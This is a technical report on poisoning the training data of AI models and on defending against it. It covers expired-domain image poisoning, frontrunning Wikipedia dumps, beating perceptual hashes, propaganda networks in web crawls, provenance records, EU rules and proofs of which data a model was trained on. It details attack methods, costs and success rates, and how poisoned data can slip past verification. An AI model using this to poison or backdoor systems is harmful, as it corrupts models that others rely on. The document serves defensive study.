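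An expired domain is only useful to an attacker if people still download the dataset. To measure this, the team bought six domains from each dataset, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests they received. They answered every image request with a "not found" error and served no poisoned data. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, so the team had to separate dataset downloads from ordinary web crawling. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the listed images under their control, from all six domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The true number was probably higher, because downloads split across several machines would not have met the test.

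The buyer of a domain controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack under this restriction on their own copy of LAION-400M. They trained a CLIP model, which learns to match images with text. To make the model label a particular picture as an apple, they found 1,000 images on cheap expired domains whose captions contained the word "apple" and replaced them with that picture. They tried this with ten pictures and ten labels, and it worked for six of them. In a second version, they used captions that the dataset had marked as unsafe, so that a content filter would block harmless pictures. This worked for nine out of ten.

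Attacking each picture required changing only 0.00025% of the dataset. However, the team ran all the attacks in a single training run to save money, so the model saw up to 20,000 replaced images, or about 0.005% of the dataset. A single run also gives little idea of how much the success rate varies. Each attack changes only how the model classifies one picture chosen in advance, and the model can still recognise apples in other pictures.

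The team found no sign that anyone had used split-view poisoning in practice. They looked for domains where both the images and the owner had changed since the dataset came out. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they compared images by visual similarity and found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator and served advertisements. The search of LAION-400M was less thorough. More than four million of its domains hosted at least one altered image, and the team inspected a few thousand of these domains without finding anything malicious. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoored models, still warns of the risk from expired domains.

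### What a strict hash check throws away

The maintainer of a list of image addresses can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing the SHA-256 hash of each image as first collected. Users then discard any image that no longer matches its hash. This works as long as the maintainer computed the hash before the attacker took control of the address. But website owners resize images, recompress them and upload better copies, and each of these changes the hash, so users discard harmless images too.

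Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 files for Conceptual Captions 3M, so they could measure how many images a strict check would reject. When they downloaded the dataset again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The check would therefore reject 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online, and leave a third of the original dataset.

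Nearly all of the discarded images were probably harmless. An attacker could have bought control of about 2,600 images for $1,000, and the check would discard roughly 700 images for each of those. LAION's maintainers responded to the team's warning by making hashes optional. The team explains that "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one."

A perceptual hash looks like a good compromise because it is designed to stay the same when an image changes only slightly. A simple kind shrinks the image to a few grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the rest. Four squares with brightness 200, 50, 180 and 30 have an average of 115, so the hash is 1010. After compression, the values might be 196, 55, 183 and 28, which still give 1010. Practical versions use many more measurements and usually allow a few digits to differ.

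An attacker can exploit the same tolerance. Suppose the squares of a poisoned image have brightness 120, 110, 119 and 90, which gives the hash 1110. Darkening the second square to 100 changes the hash to 1010, and the image now passes as the original. Real perceptual hashes are harder to fool, but researchers have done it repeatedly, and an attacker who knows the published hash can keep trying in private. The perceptual hashes that come with COYO-700M are useful for finding images that have changed by accident, but they give little protection against deliberate attacks.

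The team's search for real attacks suggests a less wasteful filter, which would discard an image only if its hash has changed and its domain has a new owner. Among the domains in Conceptual Captions 3M with more than ten images, this rule would have flagged only three. Two were false alarms, where the registration had lapsed but the owner was the same. The filter would miss a hacked website or an owner who turned malicious, and it relies on accurate registration records. For expired domains, though, it seems much better than losing 62% of the data.

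### Who checks the hashes

Six of the datasets in the study now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. But three other large datasets, MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, were released in 2023 after the team had published its warning, and none had hashes when the team last updated its list for a 2024 conference.

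Published hashes may go unused. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older datasets of faces, included hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them.

Most people now download the larger datasets with img2dataset, a free tool that accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the team's domains. The team added an option to check each image's SHA-256 hash against the published one, but users have to turn it on. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, version 1.47.0 computes and saves each image's hash by default. A developer who forgot to turn on the check can therefore compare the saved hashes with the published ones later. The saved images can't be used for this because the tool normally resizes them.

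The page's example of a hash check uses MD5, an older function for which attackers can easily produce collisions, meaning two different files with the same hash. A dishonest website owner could create two such images and swap one for the other after a dataset has listed the first. A stranger who buys an expired domain could not easily do this, because matching the MD5 hash of somebody else's image is still very hard. Developers should use SHA-256 wherever the dataset provides it.

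### Frontrunning a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live site and instead publishes dumps, which are exports of all its articles. An attacker can poison a dump by editing an article shortly before the export process copies it. Even if moderators revert the edit a few minutes later, the dump will still contain it, and so will any training corpus built from that dump.

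Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia could get into a dump. They based this on 18 months of public edit records and made no edits of their own. They made cautious assumptions about the attacker's timing and allowed one attempt per article, but they did not account for Wikipedia's power to block accounts and limit how fast accounts can edit, which would make an attack on a large share of the encyclopedia very difficult.

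A small attack is more realistic. For the gibberish backdoor, 250 poisoned documents were enough. At the 6.5% rate, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get that many poisoned articles into a dump. The equivalent attack through website comments needs about 192,000 pages. Smaller editions of Wikipedia are often more exposed. Of the 35 other languages studied, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the highest rate was 25.3%.

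Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, but it is a tiny part of a modern corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf and colleagues, puts its share of documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, at 0.067%. But developers sometimes repeat Wikipedia several times in the training mix because of its quality, which would also repeat any poisoned text in it.

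Carlini and colleagues proposed two defenses that force an attacker's edit to survive for longer. The first is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that the attacker does not know when each article will be copied. Moderators take 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so the chance that an article is copied before they revert the edit is 2.5/24, or about 10%. The team calculates that random order would therefore protect 89.5% of articles, assuming that the attacker does not use other accounts to restore the edit.

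The second defense is to hold the snapshot for a day before releasing it and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Wikipedia would have to ignore corrections from everyone else, or attackers could use the waiting period to delete good text. In the team's data, editors made 50% of reverts within five minutes and 90% within a day. A one-day hold would therefore cut the share of malicious edits that get through from about half to a tenth.

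Each defense would still let through about 10%. This figure is not comparable with the 6.5% estimated for an attack with no defense, because the lower figure allows for an attacker who often gets the timing wrong. An attacker who edited exactly five minutes before the copy would succeed about half the time, and either defense would cut that rate to roughly a fifth. All these calculations rely on edits that somebody eventually reverted, so they don't account for subtle changes that no editor notices, which would survive a hold of any length.

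The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem when the team reported it. It has since changed its exports, but apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, describes a new set of exports and a move from two dumps a month to one. An attacker now has fewer chances, but each dump remains the latest for longer. The foundation is also keeping the old process for the file of current articles that many users download.

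The new exports do have better integrity checks. Each comes with a file of SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). Another entry, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*, describes daily and monthly comparisons between the export system's data and Wikipedia's database. These checks can reveal a corrupted download or a missing revision, but they don't protect against frontrunning, because the malicious edit is in the database when the export runs. None of the three entries mentions random order or a hold for reverts.

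Developers can create their own hold by taking last month's dump and using the public edit history to remove any revision that editors have since reverted. Those who need fresher text can pay for a feed from Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which gives each article version a machine-learning estimate of how likely editors are to revert it. Filtering on these scores will hold back some good edits. In the service's own example, an editor with 1,632 previous edits tried to simplify a table cell in the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics, and the model estimated a 72% chance of a revert.

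### Agreement between websites

A raw crawl has no original version to compare it with and no moderators to correct it. A page may also change completely between two crawls for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues suggest looking for agreement between websites instead, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many of them. An attacker who controls only one expired domain could not then get a poisoned pair accepted.

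Agreement is harder to measure in text, where two sites can make the same claim in different words. Developers also routinely remove duplicates, so they would have to count the sites that agree before doing so. A strict rule requiring agreement would discard much valuable writing, because most original work first appears in one place. Agreement therefore makes more sense as one reason to trust a claim than as a condition for keeping a page.

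The method also fails if one attacker controls many websites. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin sites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reported that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 from its English-language site a year later. The later figure is equivalent to about 0.002% of a monthly crawl of two billion pages. A developer who counted the network's sites as independent sources would find that many of them agree.

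DFRLab expects this material to skew future models' answers about Russian foreign policy, but it measured only how much of the material the archive contained. The model it used for testing, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data up to December 2023, before most of the articles existed. When the researchers gave the model the opening sentence of an older article, published by the Russian state broadcaster RT in January 2023, it completed the rest almost word for word. It could not do this for articles from Reliable Russian News, another Russian influence site, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

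Some propaganda stays out of training data because of how its publishers built their websites. Common Crawl does not run JavaScript, so when it visited sites in Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese public relations firms, it often saved pages with no article text. Paid press releases on the same network did not have this problem, and Llama reproduced one of them almost exactly. Press releases can also create false agreement, since dozens of respectable sites may carry the same text from a single author.

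An attacker can insert poison by posting comments on websites that other people own. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned from a late 2025 crawl. When they inserted poisoned comments into saved copies of these pages, 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives the 0.13% inclusion rate. Pages with their original comments passed the filters only 7.2% of the time, so most rejections had nothing to do with the poison.

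Some developers use another model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. They also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models' output showed the same bias. Later training on clean conversations weakened the bias, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. It is uncertain whether this trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

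### Poison Fountain

Website owners can also poison their own pages. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that began in January 2026 and asks them to do so. Its organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it. They provide links to poisoned data, and participants hide these links in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to find. The data is reportedly code with logic errors and other bugs. A source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

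There appears to be no published evidence that Poison Fountain has harmed a model. When Landymore wrote about it, about a week after the launch, it was unclear how many websites would join or whether companies could easily filter out the data. The web already contains a lot of faulty code, so a modest amount more may make little difference. The project could still be hard to defend against. The participating sites are independently owned, no domain has changed hands, and the organisers promise a practically endless supply of data, which would make the poison hard to catch by removing duplicates. Crawlers can block the addresses that supply the poison once somebody identifies them, but this will not remove copies that website owners have pasted into their own pages. A developer would have to test the code itself to catch those.

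## Provenance records and what suppliers must disclose

Some poison gets past every check during collection, and the developer only learns of it later, when a supplier reports a break-in or researchers expose a network of fake websites. The developer then has to find every training set that contains data from that source. Each processing stage produces files with new hashes, so the developer needs a record that links each new file to the files it was made from.

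*PROV DM*, a data model from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing. In a training pipeline, the entities are files and datasets, and the activities are jobs such as a crawl or a filtering run. The responsible party is often a program, so a useful record names both the program and whoever started it.

### A sample record

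The record below describes a fictional text dataset that a developer made by filtering two other datasets. One came from Larkspur, a fictional company that sells forum posts. The hashes are shortened to four characters.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | forum-filtered, version 3, created 12 March 2026 |
| Inputs | forum-raw (7c1e) and help-pages (b09d) |
| Sources | forum-raw: three hobby forums, bought from Larkspur; help-pages: the developer's own website |
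| Collected | forum-raw: 2 to 6 March 2026, delivered 9 March; help-pages: 1 March |
| Licence | forum-raw: contract 118, training allowed; help-pages: own material |
| Step 1 | Remove markup with strip.py, code version 4fa2 |
| Step 2 | Remove duplicates with dedup.py, code version 4fa2 |
| Step 3 | Drop documents that score below 0.6 for quality, with filter.py, code version 91c0, and scoring model q2 (5d3b) |
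| Documents | 2,400,000 in, 1,510,000 out |
| Responsible | Program clean-job, started by M. Okafor |
| Output | e52a |

A dataset's provenance record should identify each input file by hash as well as name. The hashes matter more, because teams reuse names and several files may be called forum-raw. The record should also include code versions, so that an investigator who finds a tampered script can find every dataset it was used on. It should identify the scoring model used to filter documents, because an attacker who controlled that model could let poisoned documents through. A separate service should sign the record, as with the data.

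### Finding a compromised supplier's data

Suppose Larkspur now reports that an intruder had access to its systems in early March. The developer's other records, reduced to their inputs and outputs, look like this:

| Output | Made from |
|---|---|
| forum-filtered (e52a) | forum-raw (7c1e), help-pages (b09d) |
| chat-mix (31f8) | forum-filtered (e52a), books (0ac4) |
| forum-german (90bb) | forum-filtered (e52a), by machine translation |
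| support-faq (a6d0) | help-pages (b09d) |
| Spring training set (c4e7) | chat-mix (31f8) |
| Autumn training set (d815) | forum-german (90bb), support-faq (a6d0) |
| Support training set (f20c) | support-faq (a6d0) |

The search starts with a list that holds only the hash of Larkspur's delivery, 7c1e. The developer finds every record that has a listed hash among its inputs, adds that record's output to the list, and repeats until there is nothing new to add. The first pass adds e52a, the second adds 31f8 and 90bb, and the third adds c4e7 and d815. The Spring and Autumn training sets may therefore contain Larkspur's data, and the Support set does not. A text search for "Larkspur" would have missed both training sets, because the company's name doesn't appear in their records.

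The developer can conclude only "may contain" from these records, because the filter could have removed every Larkspur document. If each document also carries its supplier's number, as in Sentry, the developer can count the Larkspur documents that remain and remove only those. Dates can also narrow the search. For example, an intruder who got into Larkspur's servers on 20 March could not have altered a delivery there that was made on 9 March. But relying on dates is unwise in the first days after an incident, when nobody is sure how long the intruder was there.

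Poisoned data can also affect other datasets through a model. If the developer had trained the scoring model q2 on Larkspur's posts, the poison could have influenced which documents passed the filter, even in datasets that contain no Larkspur text. The same search can find these datasets if the developer also keeps a record for each model, with its training set as the input and the model as the output. The list of affected datasets may then become very long, so it seems sensible to separate direct from indirect exposure.

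The search fails silently when a record is missing. If a team records each job with probability *r*, and gaps are independent, a chain of *k* jobs is complete with probability *r*^*k*. Three records connect Larkspur's delivery to the Spring set, so if *r* is 90%, the chain is complete with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. A team can usually detect a missing record, because every input should be either a logged delivery or the output of another record. If the record for forum-filtered were missing, for example, e52a would appear as an input that is neither. This check does not reveal an input that somebody left out of a record. To prevent such omissions, the system that runs the job should write the record from the files the job opened.

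### Five formats

A private record can take any form. Once data passes between organisations, they need a common format, and there are several to choose from.

| Format | One record describes | Use in the Larkspur search |
|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX | A software system and its components, including models | Listing the datasets behind each model |
| SPDX | A software system and its components, including datasets | The same, with licence statements for each dataset |
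| Croissant | A dataset | Tracing files, columns or single values to their origin |
| Data & Trust Alliance standard | A dataset | Giving every delivery the same description |
| Content Credentials | One picture, video or sound file | Checking where a single file came from |

CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Security teams use these lists to find which products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw, a problem much like finding Larkspur's data. The standards body Ecma International gives 1.7 as the current version of CycloneDX in its *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Specification* (2025). OWASP, the security foundation that develops CycloneDX, reports in *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon* that more than 300 tools support the format, and that version 2.0 was due in autumn 2026, with Ecma's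 approval expected in December.

CycloneDX version 1.7 added citations, which state where a piece of information in the record came from and who is responsible for it (OWASP, *CycloneDX v1.7 Released*). Citations help because several tools and people often fill in one record, and a licence that a lawyer confirmed deserves more confidence than one that a script guessed.

SPDX's *Specifications* lists 3.0 as the current version of SPDX, a Linux Foundation project. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for 3.1 in January, for testing only. Version 3.0 has a dataset profile, with fields for how the data was prepared, its characteristics and how to access it. SPDX is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, but that text is older than version 3.0 and lacks the dataset profile, so a contract that asks only for the ISO standard won't require suppliers to provide those fields. The Linux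 Foundation's *SPDX 3.0 Revolutionizes Software Management in Systems with Enhanced Functionality* quotes Huawei as saying it uses SPDX to manage dataset compliance on its model platform.

Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes datasets in enough detail for a training program to load them. Version 1.1, released in January 2026, added provenance records based on the W3C model. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) shows how to attach these records to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. In one example, each image label includes the identity of its annotator. If an attacker had infiltrated a labelling firm, the developer could use these identities to remove the attacker's labels and keep the rest.

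MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, including those on the hosting sites Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, and reports that Common Crawl has adopted version 1.1. That makes Croissant the most widely used of the dataset formats, but the figure does not show how many datasets have a usable history. A hosting site can generate basic Croissant metadata from a dataset's existing description. Provenance and file hashes are optional, although MLCommons strongly recommends hashes for datasets with version numbers.

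For datasets that are still growing, MLCommons advises publishers to leave out the hash of any file they expect to change, because an outdated hash would make good downloads fail. It also advises them to keep the same version number for routine updates. Two developers could therefore download different data under the same version number and have no published hash to compare them against. Developers should hash their own copies and note the date.

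The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, wrote its standard with members that include IBM, Mastercard, Pfizer and Walmart, according to CDP Institute's *New Data Provenance Standards Launched*. Version 1.0.0 is now the basis for work at OASIS, a standards organisation. Other backers of that work include Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat (OASIS, 2025). OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a first draft, dated 7 May, to public review until 12 June. The Alliance's fields have also been added to Hugging Face's model cards, according to OASIS's *Data Provenance (DPS) TC*. Another standard, ISO/IEC 5181, had reached its final draft by July 2026, according to DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

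Content Credentials store a provenance record inside the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, maintains the format. A camera or editing program records who made the picture, the tool used and any edits, adds a hash of the picture, then signs the record and embeds it. Leica and Sony have built this into some cameras, and OpenAI attaches credentials to images its models generate. The NSA, CISA, the FBI and partners recommend Content Credentials for tracking media, but caution that the credentials give context about a file and cannot establish that its content is true.

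A developer who trains on text would probably do best with Croissant 1.1 for each dataset and a bill of materials for each model that lists those datasets by hash. In any format, finding Larkspur's data depends on the fields that link inputs to outputs, which are the ones publishers can most easily leave empty.

### Missing and wrong metadata

The best-known evidence on how well people fill in these fields comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. They traced each dataset back to its creators and compared what they found with the licences shown on popular hosting sites. More than 70% of the entries gave no licence, and more than half of the licences listed were wrong. Licence errors are a legal problem, not a security one, but licences are simple, public and commercially important, so publishers who get them wrong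 are unlikely to keep better records of who ran which cleaning script.

Later audits followed the links between datasets and found larger gaps. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2025), from the same initiative, examined nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, but over 80% of the source content in widely used ones carried non-commercial restrictions. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025), from LG AI Research, examined 2,852 datasets whose own licences seemed to allow commercial use. Only 605 of them (21%) still allowed it after the team had traced all their sources. A developer who read only the top record would have been wrong about most of these datasets, and someone looking for a compromised supplier could miss it in the same way.

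Even carefully prepared records can contain mistakes. The first example in the Croissant specification gives SHA-256 hashes for two files, but both values have 32 hexadecimal digits, the length of an MD5 hash, instead of 64. A program that checked the real files against these values would reject them. In another example, the explanation describes a policy that allows general research use, but the code beneath it permits only health, medical or biomedical use. These errors do no harm because the examples are only illustrations. Software can catch the first kind of error by counting digits, but the second kind produces a valid record with the wrong meaning, so somebody has to read the record to find it.

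### Metadata lost on the way

A provenance record embedded in a file is easy to lose. Social networks commonly re-encode uploaded pictures and drop their metadata, and a screenshot never contains it. Training pipelines also lose these records. When img2dataset resizes a picture, it writes a new file, and even if the credential were copied into that file, its hash would no longer match. Extracting text from a web page normally keeps only the words. The developer should therefore check credentials on the original download and save the result in a separate provenance record.

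Most pictures on the web have never had a credential, so a missing one is not evidence of tampering. A developer who required credentials would have to throw away nearly everything. An attacker can therefore hide edits to a picture by deleting the credential that lists them.

C2PA lets publishers keep a copy of the record elsewhere and find it through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture. This can restore a lost record, but a fingerprint that tolerates small changes is no better than a perceptual hash at showing that the picture is unaltered.

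### False statements by the supplier

No format prevents a supplier from lying. Larkspur could generate half of its forum posts with a language model, declare that it collected all of them from three forums in March, and hash and sign the result, and every automated check would pass. W3C's *Final Report Draft* states more generally that provenance is related to trust but is not the same as trust, which also depends on context and other evidence about quality.

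A good format can at least show who made each claim. SPDX separates the licence that a publisher declares from the licence that the record's author concludes is correct, and SPDX's *Dataset* requires a licence statement for every dataset. OWASP plans to go further in CycloneDX 2.0, where each conclusion will carry its method, evidence, degree of confidence and the name of the party behind it. An auditor's conclusion can then be recorded alongside a supplier's contradictory one. A false statement with a name attached is useful in a contract dispute, and the prospect of a dispute may discourage some suppliers from making false claims, but it will not discourage an intruder who is using the supplier's name.

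The buyer can test some claims directly. Larkspur's three forums are public, so the buyer could fetch a few hundred of the posts or look for them in a Common Crawl archive from the same month. If a supplier claims to have filtered a public dataset, every record it delivers should appear in the original. The buyer can test fewer claims about private data, so it has to look at the supplier instead. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, recommends "know your supplier" checks, which draw on finance and export control. Even a truthful record covers only the data, and showing that a developer trained on the data it declared requires separate proofs about the training run.

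### Government advice

Most of what governments have published about training data is advice. The NSA and its partners issued the most specific guidance on records in May 2025. They advise developers to keep a signed, append-only history and to store every lasting change to a record, even a crop or a resize, as a new entry with a note of what changed. They also advise checking the database's certificate whenever a training run opens the database. If the check fails, they recommend aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

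The agencies also tell buyers to "strongly consider" requiring dataset and model providers to formally certify that their systems are free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this certificate much less valuable, because a supplier that never looks for poison can sign it in good faith. The same document has a better idea, which is to have providers describe how they filter their data and supply evidence, such as test results, that the filtering works. The agencies admit that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering at web scale, and they call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

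The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) first published its guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025. The current version, from March 2026, has the support of agencies in eight countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore. According to the guidance, hashes and signatures do not cover changes made before publication. They would therefore not help Larkspur's customers if the intruder had edited the files before Larkspur hashed them. The agencies hope that lineage tracking, which is still in development, will show every change made to a dataset since its creation. This seems too hopeful, because tracking can only show changes that somebody recorded.

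The same guidance advises organisations to quarantine and test outside data, require a bill of materials for AI products, and put security requirements into contracts, possibly including a right to audit the supplier. The contract requirements may matter most in practice, because they can make the advice binding.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what a bill of materials for AI should contain. It recommends ten fields for each dataset: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, software and parent datasets, and licence. The provenance field covers the contributing organisations, the collection method, and the cleaning and labelling steps. This is most of the information needed in the search for Larkspur's data.

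However, the list has no fields for a dataset's version, timestamp or hash algorithm, though it includes all three for models. Without a date, a customer could not tell whether a delivery came before or after the break-in, and without the algorithm, a program may be unable to check the hash. The hash field's example is a hash "over the dataset file", which does not suit a corpus of many thousands of files. Suppliers can and should add all of this voluntarily. The working group states that the elements are not mandatory and create no new requirements.

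CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with agencies from many other countries, updates the general list for all software. It largely leaves AI to documents like the G7's and, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's summary (2026), notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on the developers of models and AI systems, who then have to obtain the necessary information from their data suppliers.

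The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 10 requires developers to manage training data properly, which includes documenting where the data came from and how it was collected, labelled and cleaned. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 covers security and requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data, which it explicitly calls data poisoning. The Act does not prescribe a format for the records or require hashes.

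None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The duties for general-purpose models, which include large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, following a template from the European Commission. Models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The template requires the names of the main public datasets and, for scraped text, a list of the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, with a lower threshold for small companies. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules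 since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A summary of this kind helps copyright holders and researchers, but it would not settle the question about Larkspur, because it contains no hashes and developers need not name every company that sold them data. Developers of general-purpose models must also describe the type and provenance of their training data to companies that build on the model, unless the model is released as open source and poses no systemic risk. This description can also be quite general. A company that wants to know within days whether a particular supplier's data went into a model should secure the right to that information in its contract with the developer.

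## Proving which data a model was trained on

A contract can require a developer to disclose which datasets a model was trained on, but the customer still has to trust the answer. Signed provenance records don't prove which data was used, because a dishonest developer could sign a clean dataset, train on a different one and publish the signature with the model.

Examining a finished model rarely proves which data it was trained on. Researchers can test a model for signs that it was trained on a particular record, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that such tests can't reliably confirm it or rule it out. The evidence therefore has to come from the training run itself. A verifier can rerun parts of the training, check a mathematical proof that it was done correctly, or rely on a signed log with spot-checked entries.

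### Inclusion and exclusion

Training is a long series of small steps. In step *i*, a program *f* takes the model's weights θᵢ (its adjustable numbers), the optimiser state sᵢ (running averages that help set the size of each adjustment) and a batch of data dᵢ, and produces the next weights and state:

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = *f*(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

Inclusion is the claim that a record was in at least one training batch. A regulator might want proof of inclusion for a safety dataset that the developer promised to use. To prove it, the developer has to show one genuine training step whose batch contains the record.

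Exclusion is the claim that a record was in none of the batches. After the break-in at Larkspur, the fictional forum supplier, people using its customers' models would want to know that the tampered posts were never used in training. The strongest version of the claim is "We trained on this dataset and nothing else", because it excludes every record outside the dataset. This is much harder to prove than inclusion, since a single undeclared batch makes it false. In a run of 100,000 steps, even with perfect evidence about 99,999 of them, an attack could have happened in the remaining step.

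Even a complete list of batches leaves two places to hide data. One is the starting weights θ₀, which may already carry the effects of earlier training, as they do whenever a developer fine-tunes somebody else's model. The other is the program *f*. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that an *f* with the training data built into it can train the model without any batches, so the verifier has to limit the program's size.

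### Rerunning parts of the training

The most direct check is to repeat the training and compare the results. A full repeat costs as much as the original run, so Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a cheaper version in 2021, called proof-of-learning:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint and records which batches came between one checkpoint and the next, along with the settings.
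2. The verifier picks some of these intervals.
3. For each one, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, trains on the recorded batches and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

The comparison has to allow for small differences, because two processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. An attacker can try to hide changes within this tolerance. The checkpoints also take up a lot of space. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each checkpoint holds the weights and the two running averages kept by Adam, a common optimiser. These fill 84 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so 1,000 checkpoints need 84 terabytes. The verifier also has to see the data, which the developer may want to keep secret.

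Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) note in *zkDL* that the threat model for proof-of-learning assumes a forger who wants to use less computing power than honest training would take, such as someone falsely claiming to have trained a model. However, someone planting a backdoor may be willing to use at least as much computing power as a full training run.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. One of the two checks it adds makes the trainer commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could try many seeds and keep the one that helped them forge a proof.

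The second check relies on models temporarily overfitting to data they have just trained on. A model's error on a passage might be 3.1 before it trains on the passage, 2.7 immediately afterwards and 2.9 some time later. If the developer claims that the model trained on the passage between two checkpoints, the verifier can look for this dip. Choi and colleagues found that their checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

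The dip is good evidence that a model was trained on the declared data, but little evidence that it was trained on nothing else. A developer who trains on every declared record and secretly adds 250 poisoned documents will still produce all the expected dips. The verifier doesn't have the extra documents, so it can't check for the dips they would cause. In tests by Liu and Sharma, this method was poor at detecting added data.

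In another kind of replay, several companies carry out the same training. If their results differ, they compare checkpoints to find the first step where they disagree, and a referee reruns only that step. They can find one step among 100,000 in 17 comparisons by halving the range each time. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that the method needs only one honest company. But somebody has to pay for the duplicate runs, every company has to see the data, and the hardware has to give exactly reproducible results.

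### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the private data it used. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing it.

Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The developer claims that their product is C, with rows (4, 10) and (10, 20). The verifier picks two random numbers, here 1 and 3, and uses them to combine the columns of B, which gives (2, 16). Multiplying A by this gives (34, 70). Combining the columns of C with the same numbers also gives (34, 70), so the claim passes. If the developer had written 21 instead of 20, the last value would have been 73 instead of 70, and the claim would have failed. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the check takes about 3*n*² multiplications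 instead of *n*³. If the verifier draws from *q* possible numbers and uses arithmetic modulo a prime *q*, the chance that a wrong product passes is at most 1/*q*.

In this example the verifier sees all the matrices. A zero-knowledge system applies the same principle of random checks to hidden numbers:

1. The developer publishes commitments to the data, the weights and the intermediate results. A commitment works like a hash in that the developer can't change the numbers afterwards, but it also allows proofs about them.
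2. The developer writes the training step as a set of equations. Functions that are awkward to express this way become lookups in a public table of inputs and outputs.
3. Random challenges reduce these equations to a few values, and the developer proves that the values agree with the commitments.

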